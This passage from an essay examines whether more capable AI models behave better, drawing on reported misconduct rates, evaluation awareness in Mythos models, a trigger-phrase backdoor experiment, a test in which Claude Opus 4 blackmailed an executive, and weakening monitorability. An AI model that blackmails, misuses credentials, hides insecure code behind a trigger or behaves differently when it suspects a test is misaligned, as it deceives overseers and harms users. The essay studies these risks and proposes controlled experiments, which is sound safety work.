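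The misconduct that remains looks more like indifference than malice. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, and no openly malicious ones. It says the model took these actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 10,000 incidents in 100 million responses.

A model that behaves better isn't necessarily less dangerous. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment risk, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's report on the model. A misconduct rate of 3.1% is about 13 times lower than one of 39%, but the total damage would still go up if the average incident did 20 times as much damage because the model was more capable.

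### Models that suspect a test

All these rates come from tests, and capable models are increasingly likely to suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. This finding is part of the work behind the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

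A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and it can believe so without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure whether the belief changes what a model does by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the records from an audit of Mythos 5.2. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

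The missing information could greatly change the estimated rate of misconduct in real use. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, but suppose they applied to the same one. If suspicion made no difference, Mythos 5.2 would misuse outside files or credentials in 3.1% of similar situations in real use. If the model misbehaved only when it suspected nothing, all of the misconduct would come from the other 4% of cases, where the rate would be about 78% (3.1 ÷ 4). There is no evidence for this second, extreme possibility, but the two figures are consistent with it.

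Betley and colleagues showed that a model can be this selective. They trained one to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the user's message. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase and far more often with it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model safe. However, they built this behavior in deliberately, and a model from ordinary training might not learn to misbehave only in response to such a specific trigger.

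A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when it thought it was in a test, but a model that thinks a computer network is imaginary may be more willing to break into it. So we can't assume that the published rates of misbehavior are all too low.

Greater ability may be making the evidence about how models behave less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK institute, finds that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. One way to catch a model is to read the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but this doesn't work if the model can plan without writing anything. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says models may be getting safer and harder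 to monitor at the same time. If so, each new model's better results would deserve a little less trust than the last one's.

### Separating ability from training

A company that releases a more capable model has usually changed its safety training too, so comparing the new model with the old one doesn't show which change affected its conduct. Emergent misalignment experiments vary the training while holding ability roughly constant, and they show that training has a large effect. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would have to vary ability and keep the training the same.

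Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, using the same methods. They would then give half of the models of each size identical safety training, give the rest none, and run the same tests on all of them. The tests would need to give every model an equally easy opportunity to misbehave, and be equally hard for every model to recognize as tests.

The models without safety training are essential to this comparison, as these invented rates of misconduct show:

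| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40% | 40% |
| Same safety training | 20% | 5% |

In this example, greater ability affects conduct only by helping the large model learn more from its safety training. But companies mostly release models with safety training, so an outsider would see misconduct fall from 20% to 5% and might conclude that intelligence makes machines good. If the training rewarded bad behaviour, the same quick learning could make the large model behave worse.

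Takemoto says that controlled experiments of this kind are impractical with today's largest models. They are more feasible with small ones, although models that have only been pretrained are awkward to test because they tend to continue a text instead of doing a task. A cheaper comparison would be to give one model different amounts of time to think, which changes how well it solves problems but not its training. If it behaved better or worse with more thinking, we could rule out a difference in training as the cause.

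Either experiment would cover only the range of ability the researchers tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its assessment, the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale. Even a well-measured trend across today's models could therefore break down in a much more capable system.
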